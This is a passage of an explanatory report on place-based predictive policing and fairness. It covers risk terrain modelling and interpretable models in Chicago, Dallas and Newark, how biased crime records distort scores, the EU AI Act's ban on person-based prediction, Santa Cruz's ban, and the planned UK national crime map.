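Without the extra patrols, a temporary hot spot in Pittsburgh had a serious violent crime about once every 62 weeks, compared with once every 12 weeks for a chronic one. Residents of temporary hot spots therefore got extra police attention but much less protection from it than residents of chronic ones. This may not matter if officers park and chat to people, but it would matter if they stopped and searched them.

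The effect of the Indianapolis penalty would also depend on what officers do in the boxes. In Pittsburgh, the patrolled hot spots had fewer non-white victims and hardly any arrests, so a penalty that shifted patrols to match the city's racial makeup could have taken some of that protection away from Black residents. The same penalty could spare Black residents some unnecessary arrests if officers use the boxes to stop drivers, as may have happened in the jurisdiction that Jabri studied.

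None of the three methods corrects errors in the crime figures, whereas researchers in the Bogotá work tried to account for unreported crime. The penalty overrides the figures whether they are right or wrong. A department that suspects enforcement bias in its drug records could leave drug offences out of the model, as Pittsburgh did, without a racial quota. If it trusts its burglary records, it has to decide how many correctly predicted burglaries it would give up for a more equal map. That decision would most affect people in the neighbourhoods that would lose patrols.

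## Dallas and Newark: what an interpretable place-based model adds to fairness

Officials and residents can argue about a forecast more usefully if they know why a place scored highly. They can learn this from an interpretable model, which is simple enough that a person can follow how its inputs produce a score, or from a complex model paired with a second method that explains its forecasts.

An explanation of a complex model simplifies it, so the explanation can be wrong. It might attribute a high score to a nearby liquor store when the score depended mainly on household incomes. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) argues that such explanations can't reliably certify that a model is fair if the people producing them have no access to its inner workings.

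People can read an interpretable model's rule directly. Tissandier and Gimenez-Santana (2026), in *From Data to Action*, use four criteria from earlier research to judge whether a model is interpretable. The model should have few elements, a person should be able to work through the whole calculation, each part should make sense alone, and practitioners should understand the inputs and be able to act on them. The researchers left out lawyers' offices, which predict some crimes, because a community group could do little with that information.

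### How risk terrain modelling scores a place

Risk terrain modelling, developed at Rutgers University, scores places by nearby features such as bars or vacant lots. Kennedy, Caplan and Piza (2011) presented it partly as an answer to complaints about profiling, since police would target places with certain features instead of people from certain groups.

In *Risk Terrain Modeling for Spatial Risk Assessment*, Caplan, Kennedy and colleagues (2015) demonstrate the method on the 17,682 burglaries that Chicago police recorded in 2013. They divided the city into cells of 426 by 426 feet, about one block, and chose 24 types of feature to test. For each type, they checked whether a cell was near one or in a dense cluster of them, using four distances from about two to eight blocks, which produced 192 yes-or-no variables. A regression program dropped the variables that added little to the prediction,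 leaving 15 features.

The resulting score compares a cell's expected burglaries with those of a cell that has none of the features:

$$\text{relative risk} = e^{1.3849F + 0.6645B + 0.2525S + \cdots}$$

- $F$ is 1 if the cell is within 852 feet of a foreclosed property, and 0 otherwise.
- $B$ is 1 if the cell is in a dense cluster of buildings that the city lists as problems.
- $S$ is 1 if the cell is within 1,704 feet of a bus stop.
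- The other 12 terms work the same way.

A foreclosure nearby multiplies the expected number of burglaries by $e^{1.3849}$, or about 4. A cluster of problem buildings multiplies it by another 1.94 and a bus stop by 1.29, so a cell with all three has about 10 times the risk of a cell with none of them.

This formula contains neither residents' race nor past crimes. If extra patrols lead to more recorded burglaries on a block, its score won't rise until analysts refit the model, which weakens the feedback loop. But the weights still come from recorded burglaries, and three of the inputs are requests to the city about broken street lights, broken alley lights and abandoned vehicles, so they depend on which residents call.

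### Robberies in Dallas

In 2020 Dallas began using risk terrain modelling. The city's 54 official hot spots were much larger than researchers recommend and covered around 20% of the city. Wheeler and Steenbeek (2020), in *Mapping the Risk Terrain for Crime Using Machine Learning*, tested whether a more complex model could better forecast long-term robberies in cells of 200 by 200 feet.

They averaged the forecasts of 500 decision trees, a method called a random forest. Each tree sorts cells by a series of tests, such as whether a liquor store is within a certain distance, and is trained on a different random sample of the data. The forest was much more accurate than risk terrain modelling or a density map, but only slightly more accurate than a count of past robberies. That count is the easiest model to interpret, though it doesn't show why a place is risky.

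Wheeler (2020), in *Recent Papers on Hot Spots of Crime in Dallas*, explains why risk terrain modelling did worse. A model with two yes-or-no features can give only four scores. The method also treats all features of a type alike, although most bars or subway entrances are fairly safe and only a few attract a lot of crime. Finally, it uses a sharp cutoff at a fixed distance, whereas risk usually fades gradually.

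Treating similar places alike can be unfair as well as inaccurate. Suppose 100 cells are near a foreclosed property. Twenty of them have 10 burglaries a year and 80 have only one, for an average of 2.8. Cells elsewhere have 1.5. A model that knows only about foreclosures ranks the 80 quiet cells above the cells elsewhere, even though the quiet cells have less crime. If most foreclosures are in Black neighbourhoods, residents of quiet streets there will get patrols that local crime doesn't justify. *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2018) proves in a general mathematical model that simplifying predictions can turn a group's disadvantage into bias against it. The proof doesn't show how large this effect is in policing, because the size depends on how much crime varies among places with the same features.

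To make the forest easier to understand, Wheeler and Steenbeek split each cell's forecast into contributions from its inputs. For example, a forecast of five robberies might consist of 3.6 from the distance to the nearest liquor store, 1.3 from the poverty rate and 0.1 from everything else. Wheeler put the results on an online map, where users can click on a high-risk area to see its breakdown.

These contributions don't show that closing the liquor store would prevent 3.6 robberies. Wheeler and Steenbeek warn against reading the features as causes. In one of their additional tests, a forest trained only on each cell's map coordinates still predicted robberies very well, so the distance to a liquor store may partly indicate which neighbourhood a cell is in. A different set of inputs could produce similar forecasts with quite different explanations.

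The Dallas models also used information about race. One input was an index of how racially mixed each census area was, calculated by adding the squared shares of white, Black and Hispanic residents. An area that is 90% white and 10% Black scores 0.82, and so does one that is 90% Black and 10% white. The index alone can't distinguish them, but a forest that also uses poverty rates and other local data may be able to. Even the risk terrain model was much more accurate with demographic data than without, so the researchers reported only the version that included it.

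### Assaults and homicides in Newark

Tissandier and Gimenez-Santana compared eight models using crimes recorded in Newark, New Jersey, from 2020 to 2023. They divided the city into 1,000-by-1,000-foot cells and predicted whether each cell would have a crime of a given type in a given month. They limited three of the models to ten components, such as ten rules or ten features worth points, because earlier research suggested that an untrained person can keep about that many in mind.

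The most accurate model was an explainable boosting machine. It draws a curve for each input and adds up the results, so a person can read each curve but would struggle to keep track of them all. XGBoost, the other complex model, combined 500 decision trees. These were the results for aggravated assault and homicide together, with the last two columns showing what happened when each model flagged the riskiest 10% of cells and months:

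| Model | AUC | Cells and months with a crime that the model flagged | Warnings that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.86 | 39% | 36% |
| XGBoost | 0.85 | 37% | 34% |
| Regression, up to ten features | 0.84 | 33% | 30% |
| Points score, up to ten features | 0.82 | 31% | 28% |
| Ten rules | 0.82 | 31% | 28% |
| Density map | 0.80 | 32% | 29% |
| Risk terrain model | 0.77 | 28% | 26% |
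| Average of the past six months | 0.64 | 19% | 17% |

The best model's AUC was about four percentage points higher than that of the least accurate ten-component models, a gap the researchers consider small. But the gap matters more for patrols, which can cover only the riskiest places. In those places, the points score found 31% of the cells and months with a serious assault or homicide, about a fifth fewer than the best model's 39%. Tissandier and Gimenez-Santana prefer AUC because they want to learn about crime across the whole city, not just in the places easiest to predict. That makes sense for planning social programmes, but less so for choosing prediction boxes.

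The risk terrain model did slightly worse than the density map, although *Risk Terrain Modeling* (Caplan, Kennedy and Miller, 2011) had found the method substantially more accurate than hot spot maps at forecasting shootings. The method's advantage seems to depend on the city, the crime and the features analysts include.

Neither the Dallas study nor the Newark study reports the racial make-up of the places its models would flag, so they can't show whether replacing a complex model with a readable one would increase or reduce racial disparity in patrols.

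### What people can find by reading a model

Newark's points score for assault and homicide shows what a reader can learn from a short model:

| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Residents born in the United States | 1 |
| Single-householder families | 1 |
| Car repair business | 1 |
| Recent crime nearby, first measure | 1 |
| Recent crime nearby, second measure | 1 |
| One particular census tract | 2 |
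| Cell number 42 | 5 |
| Cell number 766 | 5 |

A reader can see at once that the score gives points for birthplace and family type, which may both be proxies for race or ethnicity. Finding proxies among ResourceRouter's 150 or so features took a program and several rounds of retraining. The score also gives two specific cells five points regardless of their characteristics. According to the score's table, five points correspond to an 81% risk, so people in those cells could remain in a flagged area however much it improved.

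The score also shows signs of error. The lowest risk it lists, for a cell with no points, is 27.6%, yet only 9.3% of the monthly records for cells in the training data had one of these crimes. The table doesn't give the cut-off at which a feature such as birthplace earns its point. The paper's appendix pairs the code for residents born in the United States with a count of employed people, so it is unclear which one the model used.

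The ten-rule model looks wrong in another way. Its rules on median age, women's median age, female-headed households and median earnings each divide the data into almost exactly the same two groups, with risks of about 2% and 20%. Four different facts about residents should not produce such similar splits. The researchers probably gave each cell a share of its census area's figures in proportion to the land it covered. This makes sense for a number of people but not for a median age, because a cell covering a tenth of an area would get a tenth of the age. All four variables may therefore mostly measure the size of the census areas, which are usually small where many people live. Such a mistake would be much harder to notice in a model made of 500 trees.

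A feature's label can still mislead readers. *The Crime Kaleidoscope* (Barnum, Caplan and colleagues, 2017) used risk terrain models to study robbery in three cities. The strongest feature in Kansas City was "drug markets", which multiplied the risk by 8.69. The researchers identified these markets by clusters of drug arrests, which depend heavily on where police look, although the name suggests a feature of the place. An early model of shootings in Irvington, New Jersey, also used drug arrests, along with the homes of 722 known gang members (Apollo Mapping, 2013). A model that scores places can therefore rely on police information about individuals.

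### Contesting a score and auditing a map

If a model is readable, a resident could point out that a vacant lot is now a playground, or a lawyer could ask in court why a cell gets five extra points. This benefit is plausible, but neither study tested it, and it requires an official or a court with the power to change the score. Journalists worked out most of the formula behind Chicago's list, but people on the list had no way to correct their scores.

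Dallas had a similar problem with oversight. In 2020 the city put a former assistant police chief in charge of a new office for risk terrain modelling. According to the Dallas Observer's *Dallas Takes Up a New Tool to Map Crime Risk*, the city's police oversight office had no remit over the new office, and no formal body supervised how it used the method. Activists asked whether the maps would just highlight areas that had suffered from redlining, the historic denial of loans and investment to Black neighbourhoods. Publishing the weights would have helped them investigate this, but they would still have had nowhere to appeal.

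Readable models should also make some audits easier. Because Caplan and colleagues published all 15 weights, an outsider with the same data could calculate the burglary score of any block in Chicago without the software. But The Markup and Gizmodo found PredPol's racial disparities without using its formula, and could have done the same for a neural network. A readable formula is more useful for finding out why a disparity exists.

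Neither kind of model shows who spends time in a flagged place. *Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns* (2026) therefore proposes using the places people visit to audit models, instead of assigning each person to a single location.

### Remedies other than patrol

The strongest practical argument for risk terrain modelling is that its features can help identify responses other than sending a patrol car. Sankin (2023) writes that when journalists asked the 38 departments in the PredPol investigation what officers did at predicted locations, none mentioned looking for what might have caused the prediction. Some departments suggested that officers sit in their cars and do paperwork.

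In Newark, analysts found that assaults clustered around abandoned properties and gave the addresses to the planning department and community groups. The groups used them to decide which properties to turn into affordable housing or public spaces. Joel Caplan, one of the developers of risk terrain modelling, had no figures on whether this reduced crime. He reported that car theft fell by nearly 50% after the city used the method to choose where to hand out flyers about unlocked cars, but Sankin mentions no comparison area.

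CEBCP's *Micro Places* describes another Newark programme that provides better evidence. A risk terrain model identified 11 factors associated with gun violence, including restaurants, takeaways and petrol stations. For about three months, a team of three officers visited these types of business in the target area every day and checked in with the managers. Gun violence fell by 35% compared with similar streets elsewhere. The researchers matched the streets instead of assigning them at random, so other differences may explain part of the fall. The programme still relied on police officers, but they mostly met managers and did not focus on stopping people.

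Changes to buildings and streets can also reduce crime. 17A's *Reducing Violent Crime* cites randomised trials in which greening vacant lots reduced nearby gun violence by 29% and better lighting cut outdoor crime at night by 39%. These trials tested the remedies, not whether an interpretable model chooses better places for them. A city could also use a less interpretable model, such as a random forest, to list risky blocks and then send inspectors to look for broken lights.

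Such remedies also do not always benefit the people who live there. Some Dallas activists feared that redevelopment in flagged areas would raise rents and force out poor residents. The city's early results were also hard to interpret. The nonprofit that ran the analysis told the Dallas Observer that risk had fallen around an intersection after a redesign added a plaza and trees, but a programme that included federal law enforcement had also led to over 100 arrests in the wider area in 2018.

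### A readable score built on biased records

These benefits help people understand or respond to a score, but the score can only be as fair as the records it is based on. Suppose a department gives a street one point for each drug offence recorded there in the past year, up to six points, plus two points for a bar and one for a vacant lot. It sends extra patrols to streets with at least seven points. Streets A and B have the same amount of drug crime, but police already patrol Street A more closely.

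| | Street A | Street B |
|---|---|---|
| Drug offences that happened | 20 | 20 |
| Share that police discovered | 30% | 10% |
| Recorded offences | 6 | 2 |
| Points for recorded offences | 6 | 2 |
| Points for a bar | 2 | 2 |
| Points for a vacant lot | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **9** | **5** |

Street A gets extra patrols and Street B doesn't. A resident of Street A can check every point in the street's score and will find that the department added them up correctly. The score is still wrong because it doesn't account for the difference in how much crime police discovered on the two streets. If the extra patrols discover more offences on Street A, its score will stay high.

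Dropping recorded offences from the score would not necessarily solve the problem. If most vacant lots are in the heavily patrolled part of the city, streets with vacant lots will have more recorded drug offences, even if the lots have no effect on crime. A regression fitted to those records will give vacant lots more points. The score would contain only features of the street, but the enforcement bias would remain in the weights. The risk is smaller for burglary, although differences in reporting can also distort the weights.

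Berk (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Predictive Policing, and Risk Assessment for Law Enforcement*, thinks unfairness in criminal justice algorithms comes mainly from the data and that the algorithms themselves are not at fault. That claim is too strong for place-based prediction, since in Baltimore different models given the same records favoured different neighbourhoods. But his point about data is a good reason not to expect interpretability alone to correct a biased map.

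PredPol's formula is short enough to calculate by hand, but doing so doesn't reveal how biased the crime records are. Hot spot maps are even easier to understand, but in Semsar and colleagues' Baltimore simulation, the long-term version had the largest racial gap in average police share in 75% of scenarios.

A readable score does make a known bias easier to correct. If the department knew the discovery rates in the example, it could adjust the points for recorded offences, much as researchers adjusted forecasts for unreported crime in Bogotá. But many of the Colombian police captains ignored reporting rates even when the screen displayed those rates.

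## The EU AI Act and the UK crime map: where law and policy separate persons from places

Since February 2025 the European Union (EU) has banned some person-based prediction but left place-based prediction legal. Santa Cruz, California, banned both in 2020. EU law does not apply in the UK, where the government is funding a national map to predict where crime will happen, partly from records about people.

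### What the EU law bans

The AI Act is the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Article 5(1)(d) bans the sale or use of AI to assess the risk that a person will commit a crime, if the assessment is "based solely on" profiling that person or assessing their personality traits and characteristics. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their reliability, behaviour or movements. The ban does not apply to AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

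Because the ban uses the word "solely", a police force could try to avoid it by adding one token fact to a profile. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, from February 2025, state that any additional element must be "real, substantial and meaningful". A system that predicts terrorism only from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status would be illegal. A system that rates children as future offenders because a sibling or friend has a high score would probably be illegal too. But if police already have evidence that two people are planning an armed robbery, such as their online conversations about buying weapons, they can use AI to help investigate them.

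It is less clear how the ban would apply to a score calculated partly from arrests, like Chicago's. An arrest is a verifiable event, but it doesn't show that the person is involved in any new crime. The Commission leaves situations that its examples don't cover to be assessed case by case.

Person-based tools that police may still use count as "high-risk" under the Act, which brings duties such as human oversight. A map that scores only places may face neither the ban nor these duties, because the high-risk category the Commission cites, like the ban, concerns the risk that a person will offend. Police who use such a map still have to follow laws on data protection, discrimination and policing. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that any system that doesn't meet all the conditions for the ban will be high-risk, which is too broad for place-based tools.

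A Commission official told reporters that the Commission's guidelines interpreting the Act are not legally binding, according to BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI*. The Article 5 bans became enforceable on 2 August 2025. About a year after the guidelines came out, Future of Privacy Forum found that no authority had announced any action under the bans, so the boundary between persons and places was still untested.

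### When a place's score becomes a person's

The Commission excludes place-based prediction from the ban because, in principle, it does not assess a specific individual. In one of the Commission's examples, software uses past crime rates and street maps to score areas of a city for burglary or knife crime, and police use the scores to decide where to patrol. This closely resembles the tools in Los Angeles and Pittsburgh.

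The ban can apply when software uses a place's score to assess a person. The Commission considers a system person-based if it predicts that a man will offend partly from his living in a high-crime area, and it is banned if it relies solely on his profile. The first three cases below follow the Commission's examples, and the other two apply the same reasoning to cases it does not discuss.

| Use of place data | Likely position under Article 5(1)(d) |
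|---|---|
| Software ranks streets by past burglaries, and police patrol the highest-ranked ones | Legal |
| Software raises a man's risk score because of the street he lives on, and uses only his profile | Banned |
| Police already have evidence against two suspects, and software combines place scores with sightings of their cars | Legal |
| An officer grows suspicious of a man because he is standing on a flagged street | Outside the ban, because no AI system assessed him |
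| Software scores a street using the criminal records of people who live there | Unclear |

Ferguson worried that officers would be more suspicious of people they meet inside prediction boxes, the areas a map marks as high-risk. The map then affects how police treat a person, but the officer makes the final judgment. Ordinary law on stops and discrimination still applies, although that person would find it hard to prove that the map had influenced the officer.

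Whether the ban covers software that uses criminal records may depend on how it uses them. Suppose three people with burglary convictions live on a street. If the software only counts them, it doesn't give any of them a score. But it could also estimate that one has a 10% chance of committing a burglary there this month and the others 5% each, and add these up to an expected 0.2 burglaries. Police would see only the street's total, but the software would have assessed each person's risk. There is a good argument that the ban covers these individual scores if they rely solely on profiling.

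### Why the ban stops at people

The Act's stated reason for the ban is that people should be judged on their actual behaviour, not on behaviour that AI predicts from their profile or characteristics. The Commission connects this to the presumption of innocence. The principle applies to predictions about individuals. A forecast that a street will have more burglaries doesn't accuse any particular person, so the principle gives little reason to ban it.

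However, the Commission warns that predictions from historical crime data may perpetuate or reinforce biases and undermine trust in the police. That concern applies to predictions about places as well as people. If police have recorded too many drug offences in one neighbourhood, those records can distort both risk scores for its residents and crime forecasts for its streets.

In 2022, while the law was under negotiation, the legal charity Fair Trials, the network European Digital Rights and dozens of other groups asked the EU to ban predictions about individuals, groups and locations. They argued that police data reflect past discrimination, so forecasts would send officers back to the same communities. The European Parliament's 2023 position mentioned location, but as one of the characteristics of a person under assessment, so even that version would not clearly have banned a map like PredPol's.

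The campaigners' argument is strong for drug possession and other crimes that police discover themselves, as the Oakland study showed. It is weaker for burglary, and a complete ban would also rule out programmes like Pittsburgh's, which led to hardly any arrests. Instead of a complete ban, legislators could have restricted the data that maps use, or required police to measure who lives in the flagged areas and what officers do there, but Article 5(1)(d) contains neither rule.

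### The ban in Santa Cruz

Santa Cruz came much closer to what the European campaigners wanted. In 2011 it was one of the first cities to try PredPol. Its police chief suspended the programme in 2017, and in June 2020 the city council voted unanimously to make Santa Cruz the first American city to ban predictive policing. The ordinance covers both software that predicts where crime will happen and software that predicts who will commit it, so applying it doesn't require deciding whether a tool is about people or places.

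The council can still approve a tool if it finds that peer-reviewed research supports the technology and that the tool will protect civil rights and not perpetuate bias. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the software. PredPol would have had difficulty meeting that standard, because the Los Angeles trial did not test whether arrests were already biased.

Banning software doesn't remove bias from the decisions that replace it. In the Baltimore simulation, ordinary hot spot maps also had feedback loops, and many of the Colombian police captains neglected unreported crime when they relied on their own judgement. A city would have to compare patrols and stops before and after a ban to find out whether it had made patrols fairer.

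### The planned crime map for England and Wales

The UK has moved in the opposite direction. On 15 August 2025 the government announced an interactive, real-time map that would predict where knife crime is likely and detect early signs of anti-social behaviour. The announcement, *AI to help police catch criminals before they strike*, sets out an initial investment of £4 million, with first prototypes due by April 2026 and a fully operational system by 2030.

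The map is supposed to use data from police forces, local councils and social services, including criminal records, the locations of past incidents and the "behavioural patterns of known offenders". Only the incident locations are clearly data about places. UKRI, the public body that funds the research, says in *How can we use the power of data to make streets safer?* that the first four projects would map hot spots, analyse offender networks and investigate how online behaviour influences violence on the street. It also plans to link criminal justice data with information from health, education and online platforms.

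One of these projects belongs to REPHRAIN, a research centre that studies online harms. REPHRAIN (2025) offered £100,000 for smaller studies of the links between online and offline behaviour, partly to help predict where crime will concentrate. The studies had to finish by the end of February 2026.

Data about people can change a map even if the map shows no names. Suppose a man with a conviction for carrying a knife moves to a quiet street, and the software raises the street's risk score because of his record. His new neighbours then get more patrols although nobody has committed a crime there. The government did not specify in its announcement whether the map would work this way, but a model that uses criminal records to predict places could easily do so.

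*Police use of AI* (Cardoso, 2026), written for the British civil liberties group Liberty, describes how Bristol's city council and Avon and Somerset Police combined such data in one database. It covered more than 90% of the city's population and included mental health records, housing status, teenage pregnancies and free school meals. Developers used it for models that gave adults and children risk scores. After years of using two of these models, the council and police found the scores inaccurate and unfit for operational use, and quietly shut the models down. Wilding and Burgess also report that an independent analyst who reviewed more than 36,000 performance scores for the force's models found "genuinely poor predictive performance" in some cases.

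The national map would score places, so Bristol's experience doesn't show that the map would make the same errors. But it would depend on similar data-sharing, and a street's score might be harder to check than a person's. Someone who sees their own file may notice an outdated conviction or a wrong address, but a resident whose street scores highly would have no way of knowing that a mistake in a neighbour's file was the reason.

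### What exists so far

By the summer of 2026 the map was still under development. Science & Technology in Policing's *UKRI Launch a £50m Research and Innovation Programme* (2026) announced the second phase on 14 April. The aim was now an "AI-powered national crime map" at street level, covering knife crime, violence against women and girls, theft, retail crime and anti-social behaviour. Local pilots were meant to cut the crimes they target by 30%, starting with knife crime.

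UKRI's *Safer Streets mission*, last updated on 27 July 2026, still gives 2030 as the date for the integrated map. It reports spending £3.5 million on 27 projects in 2025–26, covering crime concentrations and violence against women and girls. It lists outputs including a dashboard on safety in parks and a training tool for police, but no prototype of the crime map. Researchers may have delivered prototypes that the page doesn't list, so the omission doesn't prove that they missed the April deadline.

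Police already use a simpler map. According to the UK government's *Knife crime hotspots to see surge in police operations*, published on 9 April 2026, the Home Office has shared a national map of knife crime with cells as small as 0.1 square kilometres. Even the smallest cells are more than four times the size of PredPol's boxes in Los Angeles. The government is giving over £26 million to the 27 police forces whose areas have 90% of the knife crime in England and Wales. The money will pay for more patrols, cameras, knife-detecting arches and live facial recognition in the hot spots.

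Safer Streets' *Crime Concentration Explorer* (2025), a public demonstration built by researchers to show how such maps work, displays hot spots in any police force area using published crime records. These records have only broad categories, so the tool uses possession of weapons as a substitute for knife crime. Officers usually discover possession by searching someone, so a forecast that relied on this substitute could direct them back to places where they already search many Black people. The national map could avoid this problem by using more detailed records of stabbings and robberies.

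The choice of crime category is one of many decisions that affect a map. In slides about the research challenge, Davies lists three goals: measuring how analysts' choices affect the usefulness of hot spot maps, estimating how much crime different interventions could prevent, and building tools for experimentation. Research on the first goal could show, for example, that a hot spot disappears when analysts use larger areas. The goals don't include measuring which racial groups live in the hot spots, although researchers could do that with the same maps and census data.

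### The government's case and the objections

Ministers argue that the map would help police prevent crimes. The policing minister, Sarah Jones, said that most knife crime happens on a small number of streets, which is the usual argument for predicting places. The map could also help with measures other than patrol, since the local pilots combine policing with work by communities and other public services.

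Patrick Green, who heads the anti-knife-crime charity the Ben Kinsella Trust, adds that fear of knives affects how young people move around their neighbourhoods. Reducing that fear would be a benefit that arrest figures and crime counts do not measure. But whether young people feel safer may depend on how officers treat them, especially if police search the same people who fear being stabbed.

In the government's own announcement, Tracey Burley, chief executive of the charity St Giles, warned that certain communities risk unfair profiling. She also said that people can be both victims and perpetrators, and that technology must go together with early intervention and work on poverty and inequality.

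Amnesty International UK went further in *Automated Racism*, published in February 2025, six months before the government announced the map. Amnesty called for a ban on predictive policing, including tools that score places. Like the European campaigners, it objected mainly that police data already reflect racial profiling, and it added that a map built on those data would make the resulting patrols look justified. The report gives good reasons to test a map's data before using the map. It cannot show how biased the government's map will be, because that map did not exist when the report was published and its final inputs are still unknown.

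Liberty also calls predictive policing discriminatory, whether police predict where crime will happen or who will commit it, but its 2026 campaign asks for limits instead of an outright ban. Liberty's *Demand Limits on Police AI* makes eight demands of the government:

- transparency about how police use AI
- binding rules on the data police can use
- independent testing before and during use, with a ban on systems found to be unsafe or discriminatory
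- a named person accountable for every decision
- training for officers
- a traceable record of how the system reached its results
- a right for affected people to know about a decision and challenge it
- an independent regulator to enforce these standards

The rules on data and testing would suit a crime map well. A regulator could forbid using drug possession records or require a comparison between recorded crime and victim surveys. The right to know and challenge is harder to apply. Police can tell a suspect that AI affected a decision about them, but flagging a street affects residents, shoppers and anyone else who walks through it. Publishing the flagged areas and the number of stops in each would be more practical than notifying people individually.

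In June 2026 Mark Rowley, head of London's Metropolitan Police, argued that forces should not need new legislation every time they want to use a new technology. Cardoso agrees that a separate law for each technology would be impractical, but concludes that the UK needs one general law that can adapt as tools change. She wants the government to give the power to regulate police systems to Police.AI, a new body with the expertise to examine them. Voluntary oversight has a poor record in Avon and Somerset, where a 2023 records request showed that the police ethics group for AI had never met because nobody had identified an ethical issue for it to consider.

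The police chief in charge of AI has admitted that crime-fighting AI will contain bias and promised to combat the risks, according to Inner Temple Library's *Police AI chief admits crime-fighting tech will have bias* (2026), a summary of a February Guardian report. The admission is more realistic than PredPol's claim that leaving out race eliminates the possibility of civil rights violations. But the promise would mean more if police said how they would measure bias and how much bias would make them stop using a tool.

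Fraser Sampson, a former UK commissioner for biometrics and surveillance cameras, argues for more detailed and more open crime maps. He helped introduce an early street-level map in West Yorkshire about 20 years ago. In *Crime mapping in the AI era*, he objects that broader maps colour a whole district as if every street had the same risk. He thinks sharing reliable data builds trust, while critics of the early maps worried they would increase fear of crime and lower house prices. Sampson is a director of the facial recognition company Facewatch, so he may benefit from more police technology. But critics of the police can also use his argument for openness, because outsiders can check a map for racial disparity only if they can see it.

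### How far persons and places can be separated

In *Policing the poor through space* (2022), the legal scholar Carlo Gatti rejects the idea that place-based prediction is a milder alternative to person-based prediction. His most direct evidence is that both kinds of tool use similar data. HART, an English police tool that scored individuals, used their postcodes. XLaw in Italy and CAS in the Netherlands score places, but use criminal records and other personal information about people connected with those places. Five of the 19 indicators in CAS are purely economic, including property values and the number of people receiving benefits.

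Gatti also traces the shared history of predicting people and predicting places. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess worked both on a theory of crime in different zones of a city and on early methods for predicting which prisoners would reoffend. In 1942 Shaw and McKay mapped youth crime in Chicago by where offenders lived instead of where they had offended. Later researchers suggested that police might find the most active criminals through places with repeated crime. Gatti concludes that both kinds of prediction concentrate police attention on poor people and on the street crimes associated with them.

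The shared history is the weaker part of this argument, because two tools can have the same origins and very different effects. The overlap in data is more important. The EU's guidelines address software that uses a place's score in a person's profile, as HART did with postcodes, but they do not discuss software that uses personal records to score a place, as CAS did. A police force could therefore collect extensive data about individuals and probably stay outside the ban, as long as the software assessed only the places where they live.

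The British plans fit Gatti's argument even better. The national map is supposed to use criminal records and the behaviour of known offenders, and the Home Office map will help determine where police use live facial recognition, which compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. A map of places can therefore be built from data about individuals and then used to search for them. Its effect on people who are not on the watchlist also depends on where they live, since residents of a hot spot will pass the cameras more often than people elsewhere.

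As part of the same research programme, UKRI plans to develop tools by 2030 to help identify people at risk of being drawn into knife crime as perpetrators or victims. Chicago's list also combined those two risks. Officials could keep the British tools separate from the crime map, but both are meant to reduce knife crime, so police would have an obvious reason to use them together.

However, Gatti goes too far in treating any search for a difference in intrusiveness between predicting people and predicting places as misleading. PredPol's formula used no personal data, unlike CAS or the planned British map. Chicago's scores also stayed attached to people in arrest reports and prosecutors' offices, while a street's score no longer applies to someone who leaves it. Neither difference shows that patrols will be racially fair, but both are good reasons for the law to treat named lists more strictly.

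The size of a place also affects how much its score reveals about the people there. In a neighbourhood with 5,000 residents per square kilometre, one of the Home Office's smallest cells would contain about 500 people. A high score for a single building with four flats could effectively identify one household to the police and to neighbours, particularly if the forecast were for violence against women, much of which happens at home. The Commission's guidelines set no size below which a place counts as a person.
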